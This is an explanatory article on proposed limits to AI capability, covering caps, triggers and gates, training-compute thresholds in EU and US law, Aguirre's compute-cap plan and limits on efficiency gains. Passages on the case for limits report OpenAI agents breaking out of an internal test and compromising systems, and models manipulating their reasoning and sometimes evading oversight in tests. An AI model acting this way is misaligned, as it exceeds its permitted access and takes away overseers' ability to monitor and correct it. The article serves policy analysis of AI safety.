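# Limits on how capable or efficient commercial AI systems may be: how thresholds are chosen and enforced

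## What a limit on AI capability is and who has proposed one

A limit on AI capability is a rule about how powerful an AI system may become, or how quickly. Some limits forbid developers to go past a stated level, while others let them go past it if they meet certain conditions. On 30 November 2026, the heads of two of the leading AI companies asked for such limits. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which asks AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published a plan for slowing AI development. The blogger Manton Reece wrote in *Today's AI safety posts* (2026) that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman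 are more concerned with how much smarter than people it should get.

### How developers make and run a model

The systems in question are large language models, programs that write text one token at a time. A token is usually a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that together determine the probability the model gives each possible next token. The largest models have a trillion or more parameters.

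Pretraining gives the parameters their first useful values. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the correct token's score. The program repeats this across trillions of tokens from websites, books and computer code. Developers don't write the resulting abilities by hand. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls AI "grown more than designed" and compares studying it to neuroscience, in that researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model but cannot fully describe what the whole does.

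Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent (a model that can do tasks on a computer by itself). Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models have learned through reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought, which is long working before the answer.

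Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters usually stay fixed, but the user can still get better answers by letting the model reason for longer or by running many copies at once. A system's capability therefore depends partly on how much computation it uses after training, which complicates any limit based only on training.

Engineers measure the computing used in training and inference in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference takes only the two for prediction, so the same model uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning. It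 would have to write three billion such answers for inference to use as much computing as pretraining.

### Caps, triggers and gates

A cap is a rule that forbids building, using or selling a system above a stated level. Altman and Brockman suggested one in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with their co-founder Ilya Sutskever more than three years before their November post. They wrote that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast the capability of the most advanced models grows each year. Such a cap rises over time, but a developer that has used up the year's allowance has to wait.

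A trigger is a threshold above which a developer has extra duties but may still proceed. For example, the same 2023 post proposes an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect and audit every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Smaller projects would need neither licences nor audits. The three founders would also let this authority restrict how widely a developer deploys a system, and any such restriction would in effect turn the trigger into a cap.

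A gate is a cap that lifts once the developer shows that stated safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration because it is hard to be as rigorous about an AI model as about an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

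Triggers and gates are easy to confuse because both require the developer to do something at a threshold, such as audit the model. If an audit required by a trigger finds a serious problem, the developer may have to report it but can continue the project. Under a gate, the same finding prevents the project from going further.

It also matters when a gate applies. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover describes a popular version that applies at release. A company must convince outside auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape human control, and must halt development until it has met their concerns. Westover thinks this comes too late. Thieves could steal an algorithmic discovery before the company releases anything, and a developer that plans to slow down only when danger is close relies heavily on being able to stop in time.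 OpenAI's gate applies earlier, during training.

### The five parts of a limit

Any working limit has five parts: a measured quantity, a maximum value for it, a condition for raising that maximum, someone who checks compliance, and a penalty for exceeding it. For a speed limit, these might be speed, 50 kilometres per hour, a rebuilt junction, a police officer with a radar gun, and a fine.

People disagree even about which quantity a limit on AI should apply to. Candidates include the computing power that goes into a model, how efficiently a developer uses that power, the model's test results, and its error in predicting text. At The Curve, a conference of AI executives, officials and researchers in Berkeley in October 2026, several speakers said that society may want to limit how intelligent future systems become, but they gave few details. Casey Newton, in *Does intelligence need a hard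 cap?* (2026), listed some possible restrictions: rules against using frontier models for AI research, ceilings on a system's computing power or on the number of copies it may run, and a ban on releasing models past a certain level. Newton also thought that there was not yet a way to enforce any of these, and that no single company or country could impose them.

### OpenAI's proposals from 2023 to November 2026

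The 2023 post described it as conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and called for the leading projects to coordinate before then. It did not specify an acceptable yearly rate of growth in AI capability or how to measure it. It was more specific about oversight. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of the practices that an international agency might later require, and individual countries could then impose them. Tracking computing power and energy use would make the scheme more practical.

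In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to back an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified level appear in a given jurisdiction. This definition leaves open whether such systems should ever appear.

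Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* followed on 6 September. Based on OpenAI's internal results, Pachocki expected that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He wanted governments or the industry to turn the companies' voluntary safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, into mandatory "safety bars" for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. This proposal is a gate, but it lacks details. As Zach Mink noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Pachocki gave no number that would start a pause, no duration and no detailed plan for enforcement.

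Altman and Brockman's post of 30 November is based on two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits can loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive capability threshold.

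The quantity to be limited is only partly settled. Altman and Brockman want to limit capability relative to people, and they favour measuring it with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. But a prediction score alone does not show how far a model is ahead of a person. Someone would have to work out which score corresponds to which gap, and Pachocki's own essay suggests that this will be hard. He writes that the intelligence that comes from scaling up models is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that a model can surpass people on some abilities while lagging on others.

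They do not say where the first limit should be, and they leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, according to Ana Maria Constantin in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

The condition for raising the limit is the most developed part of the proposal. Passing the first threshold should depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still reliably follow what a model is doing. The companies would still need to agree on how good the monitoring has to be.

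The proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what the penalty for a violation would be. Hamza Faisal, in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), adds that Altman and Brockman do not mention government involvement, whereas Amodei had set out principles for legislation a few hours earlier. The omission is odd for OpenAI, since its 2023 post and Pachocki's essay had both named possible enforcers.

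| Part of the limit | May 2023 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Yearly growth of frontier capability; capability or computing power for inspections | No measure named | Capability relative to people, with text prediction as a yardstick |
| Value | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Condition for raising it | Blank for the growth limit | Meeting mandatory safety bars, not yet written | Demonstrated safeguards, with monitorability as the first test |
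| Checker | An international inspection authority | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies | Blank |
| Sanction | Restrictions on deployment, at the authority's choice | Blank | Blank |

The education writer Stephen Downes, in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), dismissed the November proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair description of its present effect, because no developer can exceed a limit that has not been given a value. But it gives too little credit to the monitorability test, which could hold back a model that performed well in every other respect if companies agreed on a first threshold.

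### The argument for limits

The main argument for limits is that AI capability is growing faster than the ability to align models (make them try to do what people would consider right) and monitor them. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), treats limits as part of a wider scheme in which safe development depends on progress in safety techniques, the ability to judge how risky a given step is, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Restraint matters most when safety techniques are behind.

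Pachocki believes they are behind now, and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". One common way to align a model is to reward good behaviour during training, but this can fail in situations the training did not cover. Another is to build on the well-behaved patterns a model picks up in pretraining, but later training can distort these when it pushes the model hard towards difficult goals. His example of the first weakness is an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents refrained from manipulating people, as they had been trained to, but kept breaking into computers.

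Monitoring is the fallback when alignment fails, and OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the chain of thought. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down. OpenAI's test results for GPT-6 Astra, the model it launched that September, support part of this concern. According to Mink, Astra never attacked unauthorised targets in a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, compared with about 48% of cases for its predecessor without production safeguards. Yet OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, and in tests that mostly told the model to evade oversight, it sometimes succeeded. Although the test conditions were artificial, the results show that a model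 can behave better on one test while becoming harder to supervise.

Altman and Brockman go further than Pachocki. Even if alignment succeeded perfectly, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A limit that lifts once safety techniques mature is enough if immature techniques are the problem. If the problem is instead the gap between machine and human understanding, good alignment would not justify lifting the limit unless people also became more capable.

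### The argument against limits

Opponents of a halt point first to the benefits that would be lost. Amodei, who wants to slow down but not stop, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Not building AI, he argues, would either deprive humanity of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The loss grows with the length of the delay, so this argument is much stronger against a permanent cap than against a gate that holds a model back for some months.

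The other objection is that a limit rewards whoever ignores it. OpenAI's founders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of developers grows. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need capable, aligned AI to defend infrastructure against hostile or runaway systems. The US government has also favoured speed. After President Trump met technology leaders on 29 September 2026, Zachary Basu summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

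Altman and Brockman propose applying the same limits to all companies so that cautious ones do not fall behind. OpenAI's own policy illustrates this competitive pressure, as it allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. An agreement among American companies would not cover Chinese ones, but Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This holds only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American work and cannot make the same advances alone.

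## Limits on the computing power used to train and run a model

*What are frontier AI models*, by the US think tank Third Way, explains that most laws that single out the most advanced AI models identify them by training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this total before training begins, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits compute for this reason, although it treats a direct limit on capability as preferable.

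### Two ways to count training compute

The first method starts from the model. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training compute C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, this gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that top speed they actually reached. Chips fall short of their top speed partly because they have to wait for data. If 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total is:

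10⁴ × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

These examples describe two different training runs. The two methods should roughly agree for a single run, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing them as one way to check a developer's figure.

The formula 6 × P × D assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so for these models P has to be the number of active parameters. If the 200-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would fall to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

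Estimates from the hardware method depend heavily on utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, estimates 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for a large model, using the utilisation measured while training a small one. A utilisation of 30%, which the report calls conservative, would have given an estimate less than half as high.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU AI Act let developers use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.17 × 10²⁵. The Commission also counts every operation equally, however precise the numbers are. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so switching to 8-bit numbers uses up a developer's allowance about twice as fast.

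### The thresholds in existing laws

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Crossing these thresholds triggers duties such as assessing risks or publishing a safety framework, but none of these laws caps the compute that a model may use.

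Both numbers date from 2023 and partly reflect the models available then. The EU threshold is meant to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It covered the leading model for most of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The higher number comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It was set for the next generation of models, and Epoch's data include none above it until xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

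The Commission has been more open about how it chose a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. It looked at eight models with roughly one billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. This method shows how large existing models are, but not at what size a model becomes dangerous. There may be no such size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides models into two groups.

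The laws also differ in what counts towards the total. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. The Commission applies a broader principle that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by AI), even data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests does not count, nor does compute used for failed experiments that added only to the researchers' knowledge.

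By mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 publicly known models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might have been. It put only two above 10²⁶: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Many developers do not publish the necessary details, so Epoch inferred some of these figures from test scores. For models whose compute it knew, estimates made this way were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. Regulators also depend on developers' figures because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to verify them.

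Epoch AI's projection in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) is the best guide to how many models are above 10²⁶ today. Its central estimate is about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its slower and faster scenarios give about 10 and 80, respectively, for 2027.

A fixed threshold thus covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold that stayed at one-tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated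 regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### Aguirre's proposal for a cap

The best-known proposal to cap compute comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for hard but adjustable limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. The training limit is meant to stop AI from becoming too powerful, and the running limit to stop it from operating too quickly. Aguirre chose 10²⁷ because it was more than any developer had used by March 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares other proposals for international agreements, which put the training cap anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

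Aguirre's main target is a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, and that a cap this high would probably still allow AI powerful enough to disrupt society severely. He therefore adds three other measures:

- **Accounting.** Developers would report the compute behind every model above 10²⁵ FLOP for training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for running. They would begin with quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each output.
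- **Liability.** Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once would have to pay for any harm, even if they were not at fault. They could escape this by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than about a tenth of the compute allowed by the caps.
- **Licensing.** Systems with more of those three properties would face stricter requirements, from no conditions at all up to government approval of a safety plan before training.

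Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation and fine-tuning. If part of the training data came from another AI model, the compute used to train that model counts as well. Aguirre traces the count back to where a person significantly changed the input.

This rule matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". If the parent took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student another 2 × 10²⁶, Aguirre would count a total of 1.1 × 10²⁷, which is over his cap. The Commission would count only the student's 2 × 10²⁶, plus any compute used to generate private training data with the parent.

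If a developer trains several versions of a model and a person picks the best, Aguirre does not count the compute used to train the others. If a program instead ran 1,000 trials of 10²⁴ FLOP each and chose the best model itself, Aguirre's rule, read literally, would count all 1,000. Their total of 10²⁷ FLOP would reach the cap even though each model was small. The Commission's exemption for exploratory research similarly covers only compute that improves the model through lessons learnt by humans. As AI systems take over more of the research, more of its compute would therefore count under both sets of rules.

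| | EU AI Act | Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for training | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Effect of crossing it | Extra duties (trigger) | Prohibition (cap) |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Training of a distilled model's parent | Does not count | Counts |
| AI-written training data | Counts unless public | Counts |
| Discarded trials | Do not count if they only taught people something | Do not count if a person rejected them |
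| Running the finished model | No limit | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

Aguirre roughly equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with 1,000 H100 chips, so the limit for running a model corresponds to about 100,000 chips. The largest known data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or 15 times the limit, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Whether its owner would break the rule depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre suggests using the speed of the whole cluster for a single model running steadily. But his underlying definition adds up only computations that could affect the same output, so separate conversations with a million customers would not be added together.

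On that second reading, the limit is very loose. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token, so it could write 500 million tokens per second before reaching 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Even 10,000 cooperating agents, each writing 100 tokens per second, would use only 0.2% of the limit.

Aguirre sketches four steps for bringing the limits in:

1. The US government asks companies that are based in the US, do business there or use American chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same, and may lift the pause if they refuse.
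2. Within about a year, US regulators require developers to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chipmakers build in controls, so that any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second needs regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing.
3. The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They restrict exports of advanced hardware to countries that stay out.
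4. Chips report their use directly to the agency, and the limits it agrees with member countries become law there. It can lower them if algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can, for example, prove that more powerful systems are safe.

The proposed limits are partly conditional, because countries could agree to raise them. Without that agreement, a developer could not get them raised by presenting good evidence.

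The first step would be more disruptive now than when Aguirre proposed it. The cap was then about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok-3. Epoch still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, but the compute used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months.

Some newer models may already have reached the cap. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud each took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The estimate assumes about 200,000 H100 chips, or an equivalent number of Amazon's, running for three months at 40% utilisation. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest current models at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and those of 2028 at 2 × 10²⁸. These figures are guesses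 based on hardware, not numbers from the companies, but they fit the trend. If they are right, a cap meant to be higher than any existing model would now forbid new models no larger than those already in use.

### What training compute misses

Aguirre expects the cap to become less useful as better algorithms get more from the same compute. Changes in how developers build models have also weakened the measure.

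Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count and interpret. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 100 million attempts at various tasks, each 10,000 tokens long. Writing these 10¹² tokens takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer then trains the model on the best tenth, that takes another 6 × 10²² FLOP. Someone who applied the formula 6 × P × D to the tokens used for training would count only the 6 × 10²² FLOP and miss more than three quarters of the total. Under the Commission's principle of counting all contributing compute, both amounts should be included. Even a correct total would not show how much capability the model had gained, because a FLOP spent on reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one spent on pretraining.

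Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "parent" model, further weakens the link between compute and capability. The student can gain much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute, and the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent toward the student's total. That total therefore doesn't show whether the parent is above the threshold.

Inference compute is the largest gap in limits on training compute, because letting a model reason for longer or running more copies of it doesn't add to the training total. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift from larger training runs to more inference could derail regulation based on training compute. He thought the effect would depend on where companies used the extra inference.

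If AI companies use computing power mainly to serve customers, a system's capability depends on how much each customer is willing to pay, and regulators cannot determine it from the training run. Ord also saw some safety benefits in this case. The first AI systems to match human experts might be so expensive to run that they would have less impact at first, and stolen model weights would be less useful without the chips to run them.

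If companies instead use the extra inference inside the lab, they can have a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers more quickly, and repeat. Ord saw this as a possible route to recursive self-improvement. It would be easier to detect under existing rules, at least in the EU, because the model's reasoning would become private training data, and the computing power used to produce it would count toward the training total.

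Lawmakers have not yet responded to the first case. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. Adding inference to the training total would not help much. If a customer had the 100-billion-parameter model write 100 million tokens on one hard problem, that huge amount of reasoning would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the model on 10 trillion tokens. A useful limit on inference would have to apply to the compute used per task or per second. Aguirre's second limit applies per second, but 10²⁰ FLOP per second is far too high to affect this customer.

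### Compute as a first filter

The main arguments over compute thresholds date from 2024, when reasoning models were just appearing. Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She thought the thresholds were based on an overestimate of how well anyone could predict which abilities appear at which scale, and that, as designed, they would probably fail to reduce risk.

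In *Training Compute Thresholds*, published a few weeks before Hooker's essay, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended a more modest use of compute thresholds. They accepted that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, but considered it the most suitable one available for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and developers can quantify it early. They argued that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should then inform what safeguards the model needs.

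The two sides disagree mainly about how much should depend on the compute threshold. If a harmless model exceeds a threshold that triggers an evaluation, the developer loses some time and money on an unnecessary test, whereas a cap would prevent anyone from using the model. The case for using compute as a first filter therefore does not justify a cap, because a cap has no second stage to correct the mistake.

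Later evidence supports much of Hooker's criticism. In the 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, Heim, Erben and Negele acknowledge that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They attribute this to longer reasoning, synthetic data and training methods in which models learn from their own attempts.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch stopped using test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because those scores also reflect the compute the models use while answering.

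Even so, nobody has found a better measure that a regulator could apply before a model exists. Erben and colleagues consider training compute the best available measure, but only for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They also want regulators to review the threshold regularly. Their proposal answers Hooker's objection to fixed numbers better than the current laws do. *Beyond Training* also keeps compute for screening models during training, and calls for separate rules once they are in use.

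A moving threshold would still not cover a small model that is dangerous because of distillation or long reasoning. Under a cap based only on compute, a developer could build and sell such a model freely. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including test results and how many people it reaches.

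## Limits on efficiency gains and on the speed of AI-led research

Aguirre expects a fixed cap on training compute to become less restrictive over time, because better methods let developers build stronger models each year with the same amount of compute. Some proposals therefore limit how much these methods may improve, or how fast AI systems may help improve them.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. To compare models from different years, analysts ask how much compute the methods of some base year would have needed to reach the same result. This quantity is the effective compute:

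effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

The multiplier is 1 in the base year. If efficiency triples each year, the multiplier is 3 after one year and 9 after two. A developer who then uses 10²⁶ FLOP gets a result that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the base year. To hold effective compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator would have to cut the limit to a ninth of that, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

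The tripling is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute allowed by a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP after two years | Limit that would hold effective compute at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (no gain) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 50× | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²² |

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

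The rates of 1, 6 and 50 in the table are the low, central and high estimates from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Long-run progress is hard to measure with a single test, because early models score close to zero on the hardest current tests and recent models get almost everything right on the old ones. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

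They then separated the contribution of compute from that of better methods with a simple equation:

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k shows how much capability rises as compute grows, and b stands for the quality of the methods. Models in the same family share their methods and differ in size, so comparing them gives k. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. With k known, b follows for any model whose score and training compute are public. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

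e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Much of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimating k from the original LLaMA models gives a yearly gain of 5×, while LLaMA 2 gives 4× and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. When k is small, extra compute adds little capability, so the equation attributes more of the progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it, so their range runs from 1× to 50×. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each point instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. Their estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

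The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the saving is larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, a rate estimated from small models would be too low for the large models that regulators care about. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, so their figure doesn't cover distillation, one of the main ways to get more capability from less compute.

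The rate may have changed since the data were collected in 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

### A compute ceiling that falls over time

The most direct response is to lower the cap every year as training becomes more efficient. A regulator would measure the compute of each training run, as under existing laws, and divide the original limit by an official estimate of the efficiency multiplier. Aguirre's plan leaves such cuts to an international agency.

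The weak point is the multiplier. Suppose the regulator assumes that efficiency triples each year when it actually grows sixfold. After two years the limit would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer at that limit could obtain 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, four times the intended amount. If efficiency had not improved at all, the same schedule would have cut developers' allowance to a ninth for no reason. If the multiplier were set at the top of Ho and colleagues' range, the limit would fall within two years to less than the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

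Better data would narrow the range, but developers keep much of it secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. A regulator setting a falling ceiling would need access to this kind of information.

A single ceiling would also affect companies unequally, because it would be set as if every company used the best methods. A company still using the base year's methods would lose eight ninths of its effective compute after two years of cuts, while the most efficient company would lose nothing.

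Enforcement gets harder as the compute limit falls, because smaller clusters can exceed it and inspectors would have to watch more of them every year. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% of it, needs about 290 days to use 10²⁶ FLOP. The same cluster would exceed a limit of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, and one of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days.

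### Restrictions on efficiency research

Governments could instead restrict the research that makes training more efficient, as some draft treaties would. Governments would then have to measure research activity, for example by registering projects or counting the compute used for experiments.

Small experiments are hard to detect. One that takes 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, would occupy 100 of the chips described above for about seven hours. Deciding which research to restrict is also hard. AI companies have for years used their models to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code that filters data, work that Amodei calls mundane. Faster operations reduce the cost of training, but also the cost of answering customers' questions.

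Restricting the development or use of more efficient training methods would sacrifice benefits unrelated to more powerful AI. If a new method cuts the compute for a training run by two thirds, a 90-day run takes 30 days on the same chips and uses about a third of the electricity. A ceiling on training compute that falls as methods improve avoids most of this loss, because developers may still find and use better methods. They save money but cannot use the savings to train a more capable model. However, cheaper training also brings a given capability within reach of more people, including some who will ignore the ceiling.

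Efficient methods also spread through published papers and employees who change jobs, so restricting research at one company may achieve little if others continue. A ceiling that applies to every developer works better here, because inspectors do not need to know where a method came from. Secrecy could also slow the spread, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that it still knows things its competitors do not. But secrecy makes it harder for an outside regulator to learn how far to lower the ceiling.

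### Limits on how much research AI may do

AI systems now do part of the research that produces these gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and that this outcome is not inevitable. A limit could apply well before that point by restricting how much of a company's AI research its models may do.

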